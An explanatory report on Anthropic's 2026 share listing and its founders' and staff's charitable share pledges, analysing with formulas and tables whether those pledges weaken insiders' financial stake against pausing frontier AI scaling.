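# Charitable Pledges of AI Company Shares and Whether They Weaken Staff Stakes in Scaling

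## The shares, the promises to give them away, and the question of a pause

Charitable pledges of AI company shares are promises by an AI company's founders and employees to give some of their shares to charity. The largest and best-documented programme is at Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and about half its staff pledge shares that the company matches with extra shares. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, and outside estimates valued the pledges at roughly $260 billion at the early December share price.

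Some people think AI developers should at some point stop scaling, that is, stop training and releasing ever more capable models, usually with more computing power. A pause is a halt or marked slowdown in developing such frontier models, by one company or by all of them. It would probably cost shareholders money, and many of the people best placed to call for one from inside a company are shareholders. Those who have promised most of their shares to charity may have much less to lose, depending on how they came to hold the shares and how they give them away.

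### How staff get shares, and how they part with them

Young technology companies pay people partly in shares, both to save cash and to make them care how the company does. Anthropic gave the second reason in an explanation of ordinary corporate governance, writing that paying directors in stock helps align their incentives with stockholders' financial interests. The same reasoning applies to engineers, who have less say over the company but may have most of their savings in it.

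Employees usually receive their shares gradually. A company might grant a new engineer 4,000 shares that vest over four years, which means she earns the right to them in steps as long as she stays. If she leaves after two years, she keeps 2,000 and loses the rest. She generally can't sell a share or give it away until it vests, but she already has reason to care what it will be worth.

Even vested shares in a private company are hard to sell, because there is no open market for them. Companies address this by holding tender offers, in which staff may sell some of their shares to approved buyers. Between tender offers, an employee can hold shares worth millions while having an ordinary bank balance.

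A stock market listing creates an open market for a company's shares, but the banks that run the listing normally insist on a lock-up, a period when insiders may not sell, to keep heavy selling from driving down the price. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reported that many Anthropic employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and that the co-founders face a longer wait. During a lock-up, insiders who plan to donate their shares still hold them and gain or lose with the price, just like those who plan to keep the money.

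American donors who give shares often give them to a donor-advised fund (DAF), a charitable account whose sponsor, itself a charity, legally owns the assets in it. Donors get the tax deduction when the shares go in and cannot take them back, but they can recommend how to invest the money and which charities should get it. Canelakes notes that these accounts have no annual payout requirement, so shares can stay in a DAF for years, rising and falling in value. The sponsor can also sell them in the first week and buy less volatile investments. This choice doesn't change the donor's own wealth, but it can greatly change how much there is to give.

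### The November 2026 listing

On 18 November 2026 Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 range it had marketed. The sale came to $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion on a "fully diluted" basis, which counts shares that staff and others have a right to receive but don't yet hold. The underwriting banks then used an option to buy a further 147 million shares, and Anthropic (2026) put the final proceeds at about $93.5 billion. Existing holders sold only 23.6 million of the 1.127 billion shares in the offering, around 2%, so the listing made a great many people rich on paper but turned very little of what they held into cash.

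The price has moved a lot since. The stock opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed that day at $97.17. On Friday 20 November it closed at $88.91 amid a wider selloff. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) reported that shares of Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, fell 14% the same day. On Monday the Nasdaq rebounded by roughly 6%, but Anthropic slipped again, to $87.64. By 25 November it had closed below the $83 offer price. It then recovered, closing at $121.04 on 3 December, nearly 50% above the low, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026).

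(MarketWatch's market value for that day, $1.58 trillion, looks hardly different from the $1.5 trillion at listing. It rests on a smaller count of shares. On the fully diluted count the company would have been worth about $2.2 trillion.)

### The two promises, and the company's 20%

The co-founders (Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Chris Olah, Jack Clark, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish) have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would leave them with a fifth of their original holdings. These pledges are not legally binding. Under a separate staff programme, employees choose how many of their shares to pledge, and the company adds one or three more for each, depending mostly on how long the employee has been there. The charities therefore receive more than the employee gives up.

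In October 2026 Anthropic announced a company-owned Public Benefit Fund, to which it was committing 5% of its shares, according to its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). The announcement adds this fund to the founders' pledges and the matched staff donations, giving a larger total of "roughly 20%" of Anthropic's shares dedicated to the public good. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) reproduces the passage.

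Outside estimates come close to the company's figure, given how approximate the inputs are. The Associated Press valued the founders' pledges at $112 billion at the $83 offer price, which implies about 1.35 billion shares, or 8% of the company. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion of stock, which would draw some $53 billion in matching shares. At around $95 a share, the pledged and matching shares together are a little under 5% of the company. Adding the fund's 5% brings the total to nearly 18%.

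Of the 20%, only the founders' 8% and the employees' own pledged shares (about 1.4%) come out of anyone's personal holding. The matching shares and the fund come from the company, which slightly dilutes all its shareholders. Nearly half of the 20% therefore doesn't reflect what any individual has given up, so the total is not a good measure of how far Anthropic's people have reduced their own financial interest in the share price.

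All of it consists of stock, so the dollar value of the promises is only as steady as the market. Holding the estimated share counts fixed and changing nothing but the price gives the following:

| Date (2026) | Share price | Founders' 80% pledge | Staff pledges plus match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 November (offer price) | $83.00 | $112 billion | $66 billion |
| 19 November | $97.17 | $131 billion | $78 billion |
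| 20 November | $88.91 | $120 billion | $71 billion |
| 23 November | $87.64 | $118 billion | $70 billion |
| 3 December | $121.04 | $163 billion | $97 billion |

Between 23 November and 3 December, a rise in the share price increased the value of the charitable pledges by over $70 billion, although nobody pledged more shares. A fall in the price would reduce their value in the same way.

### Why a pause could lower the price

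A share is a claim on a company's future profits, and its price reflects what buyers expect those profits to be. Investors who value Anthropic, founded in 2021, at $1.5 trillion are paying mostly for growth that hasn't happened yet. Much of that growth depends on new models that can serve customers and uses the old ones couldn't. If Anthropic stopped developing new models, it could keep selling its existing ones, but buyers would have to expect less growth or expect it later.

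In the mildest case, a pause would delay every future profit by a year and change nothing else. Investors who discount the future at 10% a year would then pay 1/1.1 of the old price for the shares, which is about 9% less, or about 17% less for a two-year delay. These numbers are only illustrative, and the effect of a real pause would depend heavily on who else joined it. If Anthropic paused alone, competitors would keep releasing better models, and customers who left might never come back. That loss could be many times larger than the loss from delay.

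If every developer stopped together, no rival could pull ahead, and each company would save what it now spends on training the next model. Existing models would also stay current for longer, so profits could conceivably rise for a while. But investors might take a general pause as a sign that governments meant to hold the industry back permanently. The share price may also already reflect some chance of a pause, in which case it would move only to the extent that the pause was a surprise. Anthropic's stock has traded for barely two weeks, which is too little history to settle these questions. A fall seems the most likely result, quite possibly a steep one if only one company paused. The argument about pledges assumes a fall, because without one shareholders would have no financial reason to resist a pause.

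Outside investors would also lose from a pause. Alongside its listing, Anthropic sold $26 billion of non-voting shares to seven companies, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. Several of the seven also sell the chips or computing power that scaling uses. But the pledges concern founders and staff, who have different kinds of influence over the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed with the US securities regulator before listing, a special class of stock gives the co-founders jointly 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. That stock carries no claim on profits, so the co-founders could give away their ordinary shares and keep those votes. Most employees have no comparable vote, but they build and test the models, and they can object, speak publicly or quit.

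Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the general power to elect a majority of the board, and Anthropic says the trustees hold no equity and don't share in the profits. The S-1 calls them "financially disinterested". Anthropic presumably chose this arrangement because it thinks owning shares can bias a person's judgement. The founders and staff do own shares. Their pledges are the closest they come to the trustees' position, though how close is disputed.

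### What a person stands to lose

From here on, a person's stake against a pause means what they would lose if a pause lowered the share price. It excludes salary, reputation, enjoyment of the work, and whatever good or harm the person thinks a pause would do for the world. Those may well matter more than money to some people, but a pledge of shares doesn't change them. People with a stake don't necessarily act on it, and many argue against their own financial interest.

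The stake has two parts. One is private wealth: the shares a person means to keep, and what those would buy for them and their family. The other is their giving budget, the money they can direct to charity, which includes shares they have promised, any the company adds as a match, and balances in donor-advised funds. (A DAF balance counts towards the stake only so far as it is still in the company's stock. Once the sponsor has sold the shares and bought government bonds, a pause can hardly touch it.)

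Suppose a founder owns 1,000 shares and a pause would lower the price by $30. Without a pledge, the founder would lose $30,000 of private wealth. With an 80% pledge, the founder would lose $6,000 of private wealth and $24,000 from the giving budget. The total loss is still $30,000, so how much the pledge weakens the founder's stake in avoiding a pause depends on how much the founder minds having $24,000 less to give.

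That can be written down. Let *d* be the fall in the share price, *K* the number of shares a person keeps, and *G* the number in their giving budget. Let *w*, the charity weight, be how much the person values one more dollar for their chosen causes relative to one more dollar of their own. Then, treating each dollar lost as equally painful,

stake = *d* × (*K* + *wG*)

For a founder who pledged under social pressure and doesn't much care where the money goes, *w* is close to zero and the founder's stake drops from $30,000 to about $6,000. The stake drops to $18,000 if *w* is one half, stays the same if *w* is one, and grows if *w* is above one. A match also raises the stake, since it adds shares to *G* without taking any from *K*.

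It isn't obvious that *w* is low for these people. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* retells Kaplan's story of sharing a car with Dario Amodei when both were doctoral students. Kaplan recalled that they spent the ride discussing the idea of working out which charitable causes could do the most good. One anecdote is weak evidence of how either would feel about losing tens of billions of dollars in gifts. But people who were thinking about charity before they had any money might mind that loss a good deal, and the more they mind it, the less a pledge reduces their stake in the share price.

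The question is whether moving shares from private wealth to the giving budget shrinks staff's overall stake in scaling, and if so, by how much.

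## The case that giving shares away weakens the stake

Someone who gives a share away for good can no longer use it to pay for a house or a retirement. If a pause then halves the price, the charity has less to spend, but the donor's own life goes on as before. Even the tax deduction is safe, because it depends on what the shares were worth on the day of the gift. An irrevocable gift therefore does remove shares from the private part of the stake. (It may leave the giving budget as exposed as ever, but this argument sets that aside.)

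A pledge can weaken the stake before any shares move, if the donor can't revoke it. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, wrote that he had made a legally binding pledge to give half his shares to charity, though he had not yet had a chance to sell any. He expects to give away most of the other half too, but he describes no binding pledge to do so, so that half presumably remains his private wealth until he gives it away. The founders' pledges are revocable, so the argument applies to them only if they keep their word.

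### What a halving would cost a founder and an engineer

*Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) puts the seven co-founders' combined holding at roughly 1.69 billion shares. At the $83 offer price, those shares are worth about $140 billion, or $20 billion per founder on average. After giving away 80%, the founders would keep about $28 billion, or $4 billion each.

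If a pause halved the share price, the average founder would lose $10 billion of private wealth without the pledge. With the pledge, the founder would lose $2 billion and still have $2 billion.

It's hard to name anything the lost $2 billion would have bought. With either $2 billion or $4 billion, a person can own several large houses, never work again and leave each child a fortune. At a cautious 3% return, $2 billion brings in $60 million a year. Having $4 billion also isn't a sharp step down from what the founders were used to. *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026) cited a January Forbes estimate of $3.7 billion each, which didn't reflect talks then under way at a much higher valuation. The share price has since risen so much that the founders could give away four fifths of their shares and still be slightly richer, on average, than Forbes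 estimated in January.

On 4 December, Anthropic's share price reached a record $124.17 and then fell to $114.44, all within 17 minutes of the market opening, according to the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026). The fifth that an average founder would keep is about 48 million shares, which lost about $470 million in value during that fall. The loss probably didn't force any founder to spend less.

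An engineer who keeps $2 million of shares after her donations would lose $1 million if their value halved. That loss is 2,000 times smaller than the founder's but probably matters a good deal more to her. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, reported that Anthropic was advertising base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for one senior grade of software engineer. At those rates, $1 million is about two and a half to three years of pay before tax. Losing it could determine whether she buys a house near San Francisco or can afford to quit a job she has come to dislike.

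### Why the pledge may change less than it seems to

All this supports the view that the founders could personally afford a pause, but it is much weaker evidence that the pledge is the reason. If a pause cut the wealth of a founder who had pledged nothing from $20 billion to $10 billion, it would be just as hard to see what changed in their daily life. If private wealth stops mattering much somewhere below $2 billion, the founders' private stake was weak before they pledged anything.

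A little mathematics makes the problem sharper. Economists often model the value of wealth *W* to its owner as log *W*, which means that every halving hurts by the same amount, whatever the starting point:

log(20 billion) − log(10 billion) = log(4 billion) − log(2 billion) = log 2

On this model, the pledge doesn't change the founder's private stake, even though it cuts the dollar loss by four fifths. Giving the shares away puts fewer dollars at risk, but it also makes the founder poorer, so each remaining dollar matters more. With logarithmic utility, the two effects cancel exactly. The simple formula for the stake leaves out the second effect because it counts every lost dollar as equally painful.

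If the value of wealth flattens out faster than a logarithm, the result is stranger. Take −1/*W*, another standard choice. A halving then hurts the founder five times as much after the gift as it would have before. (Both amounts are minute. The same function makes the engineer's loss 2,000 times as painful as that of the founder who has given.)

These models treat the shares as a person's only wealth, but most people have other assets. Suppose the engineer started with $4 million in shares and $500,000 in other savings. A halving of the share price would reduce her wealth from $4.5 million to $2.5 million. If she had first given away half her shares, it would reduce her wealth from $2.5 million to $1.5 million. Her dollar loss would be 50% smaller, but on the logarithmic model the pain would be only about 13% smaller. The reduction grows as she gives away more, because her savings make up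 a larger part of what is left. If she keeps no shares, her private stake is zero. So pledging nearly all the shares does weaken the private stake, but pledging half may weaken it by much less than half.

There is a decent case that a pledge weakens the stake of a founder who wants more than comfort. Billions can buy a newspaper or a rival company, or secure a high place on the list of the world's richest people, and some billionaires do seem to keep wanting such things. Having $2 billion at risk instead of $10 billion might matter to such a founder, and the pledge would deserve credit for the difference.

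Influence over Anthropic is a partial exception. Sataua reported that a co-founder retains a say in the group's special votes by keeping just 2% of the shares they had at the listing, which on average is worth about $400 million at the offer price.

### The reason Amodei gave

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay on the dangers of powerful AI, Dario Amodei presented the founders' 80% pledge as a response to inequality. He expects AI to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and he suggested responses including better data on job losses and, eventually, progressive taxation. He cited the pledge and the staff donations as examples of what rich people owe to everyone else in such a period.

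Amodei also saw a political danger in very large fortunes. John D. Rockefeller's wealth came to about 2% of American GDP, which would be around $600 billion today, and by Amodei's count Elon Musk had already passed that. Amodei could imagine AI and chip companies worth $30 trillion in total and personal fortunes well into the trillions, enough that a small group might in effect control government policy. He hoped a revival of private philanthropy would help, alongside government action.

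Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei opposes a pause. He calls stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argues that if one company held back, others would build the same thing nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies did, authoritarian countries would carry on. He does want to deny those countries advanced chips, so that democracies gain a few years' lead and can use some of that time to build more carefully.

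None of these reasons depends on what Amodei's shares are worth, so removing his private stake entirely would not answer his argument. Losing the stake could change his position only if money had affected how convincing he found that argument.

Amodei's essay contains most of what someone would need to argue that pledges aid restraint. He complains that AI offers so much money, trillions of dollars a year, that even the simplest restraints run into political trouble. He also announces that he and his colleagues are giving away most of their own money, but he doesn't connect this to the problem of restraint.

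The founders don't mention a pause in their other explanations either. In *Building Anthropic*, a filmed conversation that Anthropic published, one co-founder said they started the company out of a sense of duty and made the pledge for the same reason. According to Fortune (2026), Daniela Amodei, the company's president, said philanthropy is built into how the co-founders think the company should be run.

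Hardly anyone argues explicitly that pledges make a pause easier to accept, but news coverage sometimes implies it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), on Anthropic's hiring, noted that Dario Amodei was on track to become one of the richest people in the world, "though" he had repeatedly pledged to give 80% away. The "though" suggests that the pledge makes his wealth less of a worry, but the article gives no reason why it would. The argument is natural and may well be common in private, but making a pause easier to accept is not the stated purpose of Anthropic's pledges.

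### Who pledges, and who is watching

People who have pledged shares could be unusually willing to accept a pause even if pledging had no effect on them. Someone who never cared much about being rich is more likely to promise shares to charity, and also less likely to mind a fall in the price. That would be a selection effect, with the pledge giving some evidence of how the person already felt about wealth.

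The founders seem to be an example of this. One of them recalled in the Anthropic film that when the pledge came up, everybody's reaction was "Yes, obviously we're gonna do this." Another remembered arguing for a long time that they should set up a nonprofit to do only safety research, which would have had no shares to pledge. These are friendly recollections from the company's own film, but if they are roughly right, at least some of the founders were willing to forgo a fortune before they made the pledge.

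The match may help select for generous staff. A candidate who plans to donate 500 shares can send 1,000 to charity with a 1-to-1 match, or 2,000 with a 3-to-1 match, while a candidate who plans to keep every share gains nothing from either. The same job offer is worth more to the generous candidate, so Anthropic can attract more such people. This attraction has weakened because newer staff get the lower rate, as Canelakes reported. Meanwhile, the shares have become far more tempting to people who simply want the money.

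Dario Amodei seems to have noticed the temptation. Axios reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that he had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons. Anthropic also gives candidates a culture interview. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Another wrote on Blind, an anonymous site for employees, that they had honestly said they would not be happy, and that the interviewer hadn't seemed to like the answer.

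The question probably lets through some candidates it is meant to screen out. Interviewers don't all ask it in the same form, and Fore noted that some candidates spend more than $4,000 on coaching. The right answer is also not hard to guess now that the question has been in the news. It may be more telling that Anthropic asks the question at all. Someone at the company evidently still thinks the share price could get in the way of a safety decision, even with the donation programme in place.

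Separating the effect of pledging from selection requires comparing people who were alike before any of them pledged. The change in the match may allow this. Staff who joined just before the cut-off were probably similar to those who joined just after, but they got a much better rate and so had a stronger reason to pledge. If the earlier group were more willing to accept a pause, selection would be a poor explanation for the difference. The comparison would still measure the effect of the whole programme rather than pledging alone, because a larger match also means a larger giving budget. There is no public data of this kind.

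Anthropic's founders had already made their pledges when the company took two decisions that restricted use of its models, but nobody can say whether they would have chosen differently without the pledges. The company refused the US military unrestricted use of its models and lost government contracts as a result, and it limited access to Mythos, its model with the strongest hacking abilities. Axios pointed out that neither decision clearly cost Anthropic money overall, and that the Claude app reached first place in American app stores after the military dispute.

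A public pledge might also restrain people through embarrassment. In his January essay, Amodei found it sad that many wealthy people had become cynical about philanthropy, so he would look very bad if he were then seen protecting his own fortune at the public's expense. But a pledger would be embarrassed mostly by keeping the money. A founder who opposed a pause to protect the share price could cite competition from China or from other companies, and observers would struggle to tell which reason was the real one. Even when a broken promise would be obvious, embarrassment can be slow to change behavior. Fore mentioned critics' complaint that most signers of the Giving Pledge, a campaign that asks billionaires to give away the majority of their wealth, had yet to follow through.

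Having nothing to gain may do more for how others hear a person than for what that person thinks. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic over safety after four months, left two months before any of his shares would have vested. In another Axios *Scoop* (2026) he presented this as a reason to believe his warnings, saying he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. (He did still hold shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. A general pause would probably hurt those, and a pause by Anthropic alone might help them.)

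Thomas drew the same distinction when discussing whether a colleague should have turned down his shares. He thought refusing might be a worthwhile signal to others, but doubted it would improve the colleague's own judgement much. A pledge sends a weaker signal than a refusal, since outsiders usually can't check how many shares an employee has promised or how many remain.

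## The case that pledged shares still tie donors to growth

A donor who cares what her money will do can lose from a fall in the share price, just as an owner can. Suppose an engineer has pledged shares to a charity that hands out malaria nets. If the price halves before the charity sells the shares, it can buy about half as many nets. She made the pledge to provide nets, so she may well care about the drop in price.

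A match makes the loss larger. If Anthropic adds three shares to each one she gives, her gift of 100 shares leaves the charity with 400 whose value depends on the share price. The extra 300 cost her almost nothing, because the company's shareholders pay for them as a group. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the figures Anthropic showed prospective investors included a non-cash expense for charity.

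The engineer may therefore have more to lose from a pause than a colleague who made no pledge, depending on how much she cares about the nets.

### The exposure formula

Take an employee with one unit of shares who pledges a fraction *p* of it. For each share she gives, the company adds *m* more. She keeps 1 − *p*, and her giving budget holds *p*(1 + *m*). As before, *w* is her charity weight. For each dollar the price falls, her stake is

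(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 + *m*)*w*

Had she kept everything for herself, it would be 1. Subtracting 1 gives the change that the pledge makes:

*p* × [(1 + *m*)*w* − 1]

The pledge weakens her stake only if the part in square brackets is negative, which happens when *w* is below 1/(1 + *m*). The pledged fraction doesn't appear in that threshold, so pledging more shares makes the change bigger but can't turn an increase into a decrease.

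With a 3-to-1 match, for example, each share a donor pledges puts four shares into her giving budget. If she values a dollar for charity at more than 25 cents of her own money, a fall in the share price matters more to her than it would have if she had kept the one share.

### Three donors and a 40% fall

Suppose three people each own 100 shares worth $100 each, and a pause cuts the price by 40%. Without a pledge, each person would lose $4,000 of private wealth.

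The first donor joined the company early and pledges half her shares at a 3-to-1 match, the most generous terms Thomas described for early staff. She loses $2,000 on the 50 shares she keeps. Her 50 pledged shares are matched with another 150, so her giving budget holds 200 shares and loses $8,000. The second donor joined later and pledges a quarter of his shares at 1-to-1, the best terms Thomas described for later staff. He loses $3,000 on the 75 shares he keeps and $2,000 on the 50 in his giving budget. The third is a founder who gives 80% with no match and loses $800 of private wealth and $3,200 of giving budget.

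The last three columns add the two losses together, with the charitable one multiplied by *w*:

| Donor | Private loss | Giving budget loss | Threshold for *w* | Stake if *w* = 0.1 | Stake if *w* = 0.5 | Stake if *w* = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No pledge | $4,000 | none | none | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Early employee, half at 3-to-1 | $2,000 | $8,000 | 0.25 | $2,800 | $6,000 | $10,000 |
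| Later employee, a quarter at 1-to-1 | $3,000 | $2,000 | 0.5 | $3,200 | $4,000 | $5,000 |
| Founder, 80% unmatched | $800 | $3,200 | 1 | $1,120 | $2,400 | $4,000 |

If all three value a dollar given to charity half as much as a dollar of their own, the founder's pledge cuts the stake by 40%, the later employee's leaves it unchanged, and the early employee's raises it by 50%. The match accounts for most of the difference. A pledge is most likely to weaken the stake when nobody matches it. At Anthropic, this applies to the founders, who also have the most say over a pause.

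The staff programme as a whole is closer to the early employee's case. Based on the TechCrunch estimate that Canelakes cites, the company would add about 2.3 shares for each one staff have pledged, which puts the average threshold at about 0.3. If the share price fell 40% from the roughly $95 used in that estimate, staff giving budgets would lose about $30 billion, whereas the same employees would have lost about $9 billion if they had kept the pledged shares for themselves.

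### Where the formula needs adjusting

Tax lowers the threshold because an employee who sells shares for herself owes tax on the gain, while a charity that sells donated shares generally doesn't. If tax takes a third of her gain and she paid almost nothing for the shares, a 40% fall costs her only two thirds as much on the shares she keeps as it would without tax. The threshold becomes (1 − *t*)/(1 + *m*), where *t* is the tax rate, so the three thresholds drop to about 0.17, 0.33 and 0.67. A fall before she donates also shrinks her tax deduction for the gift, and many staff still face this risk because of the lock-up.

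The formula also assumes that someone who hadn't pledged would have kept everything, but many donors would have given anyway. Suppose the early employee had always meant to give away half her shares, with or without the match. With *w* at one half, her stake was already $3,000, made up of $2,000 of private loss and $2,000 of charitable loss counted at half. The match raises it to $6,000. The programme can't weaken the stake of a donor like her, because the pledge only confirms what she meant to do and the match adds shares. A founder who always meant to give away 80% has the same stake after pledging as before.

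The money people keep is also not all for private use. Thomas expects to give away most of his unpledged half. He also came to suspect that his pledge was a mistake, because it commits the money to charities and political donations might do more good. For a donor who thinks political donations do more good, *w* is lower for a pledged dollar than for a dollar she keeps and later gives to a campaign.

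The charity weight tends to fall as a giving budget grows, since donors fund the best opportunities first, so a large match partly offsets its own effect. The weight also depends on how much use the donor has for more private money. David Callahan, who edits the news site Inside Philanthropy, expects the founders to keep their word. In Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, he said, "Because what else are you going to do with all the money?" If the founders feel that way, their *w* could easily exceed 1 even if they have no great passion for charity. But the formula measures the stake in private dollars, and a founder who has no use for more of them might not mind losing many.

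Pledging strengthens the tie to the share price for employees who pledge because they think it is a good use of their money. An employee who pledges a share gives up one dollar of her own for every 1 + *m* dollars that her causes gain. If she cares only about what the money will do, she should pledge when (1 + *m*)*w* is more than 1, which is the same condition under which pledging increases her stake.

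People may also pledge out of duty, because colleagues did, or for the satisfaction of having given, which needn't shrink if the share price later falls. The founders also pledged when their shares were worth far less. A founder whose *w* was above 1 then might put it well below 1 now, with around $16 billion to give away at the offer price.

### A loss that donors can defend in public

An engineer who opposed a pause because she would lose the money for a house would probably keep that reason to herself, and might even trust her own opinion less because of it. If she opposed the pause because malaria charities would lose money, she could say so openly, and her colleagues might admire her for thinking of the charities.

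Anthropic's interview question about the stock going to zero allows this kind of answer. Fortune (2026) reported that the candidate who admitted he would be unhappy also said he wanted to "align doing the most good and remaining ethical while building a sustaining business". A candidate who had pledged shares to charity could go further and say they would regret the lost donations, and an interviewer checking for greed might interpret that as generosity.

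The donor's argument is more than an excuse, because the charitable loss is real. One participant in *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, an online discussion among people interested in effective giving, cited $3,500 as the charity evaluator GiveWell's estimate of the cost of saving a life. At that price, the early employee's $8,000 would save two people. If she had started with $10 million of shares instead of $10,000, the loss would be about 2,300 lives. Peter Singer, a moral philosopher who has influenced many donors in the technology industry, told the Associated Press that the new wealth was a "once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty. Someone who agreed with him would have to count the lost donations against a pause.

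The cost still has to be compared with what the pause might prevent. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025), who was joining the company to help design Claude's character, put the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's entire future at 10% or more. Staff giving budgets would lose $30 billion in a 40% fall. At $3,500 a life, that money would save nearly nine million people, though in practice the cheapest opportunities would run out long before anyone had spent that much. A pause that lowered the risk of human extinction by little more than a tenth of a percentage point would save as many in expectation, counting only people alive today.

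So a donor who shares Carlsmith's view of the danger, and thinks a pause would reduce it even slightly, shouldn't let the lost donations decide the matter. A donor who thinks a pause would do nothing for safety should count them in full. The difficulty is that both donors have to guess how much a pause would help, and each has billions of dollars' worth of respectable reasons to guess low. (Whether charitable money really bends people's judgement is a question for experiments.)

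How strongly pledged shares tie a donor to growth also depends on the donor's cause. A malaria charity that loses money because of a pause gets nothing in return. Work on AI safety would lose money too, but a pause might give researchers more time, which is part of what the donation was meant to buy. If a donor plans to fund a campaign for a pause with Anthropic shares, the campaign's success would shrink its own budget.

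### Who makes the argument about Anthropic

Hardly anyone has made this argument about Anthropic's donors in full, and the clearest statement comes from one of those donors. Replying to a question under Carlsmith's post, Thomas wrote that "having donation-pledged dollars riding on Anthropic's success is still a source of bias". He thought his own shares added very little to this bias, because his colleagues held far more stock and would give to much the same causes. He estimated that even without shares of his own, he would have 99% as much altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed commercially.

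Thomas doesn't show how he got to 99%, but a similar figure is easy to reach. Suppose an employee has a giving budget of $8 million and values just 1% of the roughly $76 billion in staff pledges and matching shares as highly, dollar for dollar, as his own gifts. That 1% is $760 million, or 95 times his own budget, and makes up about 99% of his charitable stake.

If Thomas is right, the argument about pledges matters less than it seems to. His colleagues' shares add the same amount to his stake whether he pledges or not, so they don't change the threshold. But the effect of his own pledge, in either direction, is small compared with a stake he can't get rid of. Many donors probably don't feel this way, since people naturally care more about gifts they chose and will direct than about money in a stranger's account, even when it buys the same nets. Thomas himself doesn't think the value of his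 shares influences his decisions much.

The same reasoning could apply to the company's Public Benefit Fund. According to Canelakes, Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares into it, and the board may add another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in value above a baseline. TechCrunch gave the baseline as the $83 offer price, which would mean the board could first add shares near $124.50. The record price on 4 December was 33 cents short of that. At $124.50, 2% of the company would be worth about $42 billion, so an employee who likes what the fund will do has something to lose even from a pause that only keeps the price flat.

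A commenter in *The funding conversation we left unfinished* was less specific about the motive, writing that donors who work at frontier AI companies, or hold much of their wealth in AI shares, have an "obvious conflict of interest" over campaigns to stop or pause AI. The commenter meant personal wealth, and thought Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna had dealt with their personal conflict by giving away their stake in Anthropic, though the gift might create a conflict for whoever received the shares. Under the formula, however, a donor's stake after a complete, unmatched gift is *w*, which is zero only if the donor no longer cares what happens to the money.

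Transformer reported a similar charge against Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest revision of Anthropic's safety policy and is married to Daniela Amodei. Karnofsky had argued for approaches that help companies do more "risk-reducing things that don't slow them down". Critics called this motivated reasoning. They may have meant that he was influenced by the family's private wealth, its planned donations or ordinary loyalty to an employer, and the phrase they object to is consistent with all three.

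Manifold Markets' *Proposal Anthropic equity swap* treats donors' dependence on Anthropic as a practical problem. In its example, written when the company was valued at $60 billion, an imaginary employee called Alice gives $25,000 of shares, and a 3-to-1 match brings the total to $100,000. She then swaps all of it for $100,000 in cash that an outside donor, Dave, has set aside for charity. Alice can give the cash immediately to MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, while Dave holds the shares and hopes to give away $500,000 in 2028. Alice may agree partly because she wants to hedge against Anthropic doing badly.

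If the price fell 40% after the swap, Dave would have $40,000 less to give and Alice's gift would lose nothing. Donors as a group would be as exposed to the share price as before, but Dave, who doesn't work on the models, would now carry the exposure that Alice, who does, had before. Alice's only stake would be the shares she kept for herself, however much she cared about charity.

She would also give up the chance to turn $100,000 into $500,000 for her causes. People who expect Anthropic to keep growing may be reluctant to do that. In March 2026, Transformer reported that would-be buyers were struggling to find employees willing to sell.

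## Whether the founders' pledges bind them, and what they keep

The co-founders' 80% pledge reportedly dates from Anthropic's founding in 2021. It seems to have become public only in December 2024, in a passing remark in the long film *Building Anthropic* that even people who follow charitable giving closely could miss. Dario Amodei stated it plainly in his January 2026 essay. The company's October 2026 S-1 repeats it, as does the founders' letter in the listing documents.

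The founders' years of silence about the pledge count slightly in their favour, since people who make a promise to improve their image usually tell someone. But for most of that time a founder could also have dropped the pledge without outsiders noticing, while dropping it now would be embarrassing.

The pledge's wording has changed from 80% of "our wealth" in Amodei's essay to 80% of the founders' "personal equity in Anthropic" in the S-1, as Sataua quotes it. The difference hardly matters yet, because the founders own little else. Lake (2026), in *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire*, cites a Forbes estimate that Clark was worth $23.3 billion at the close on 19 November, of which $23.1 billion was Anthropic stock.

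It could matter once founders sell shares and buy other things. Lake also cites a report that Clark planned to sell 3.4 million shares in the listing, worth about $280 million at the offer price. If the pledge covers every share he has owned, about $225 million of that should go to charity. If it covers only the shares he still holds, none of it has to. Neither wording settles the matter. (Existing holders sold 23.6 million shares in all, which is almost exactly seven times Clark's planned sale, so the sellers may simply have been the seven founders in equal parts.)

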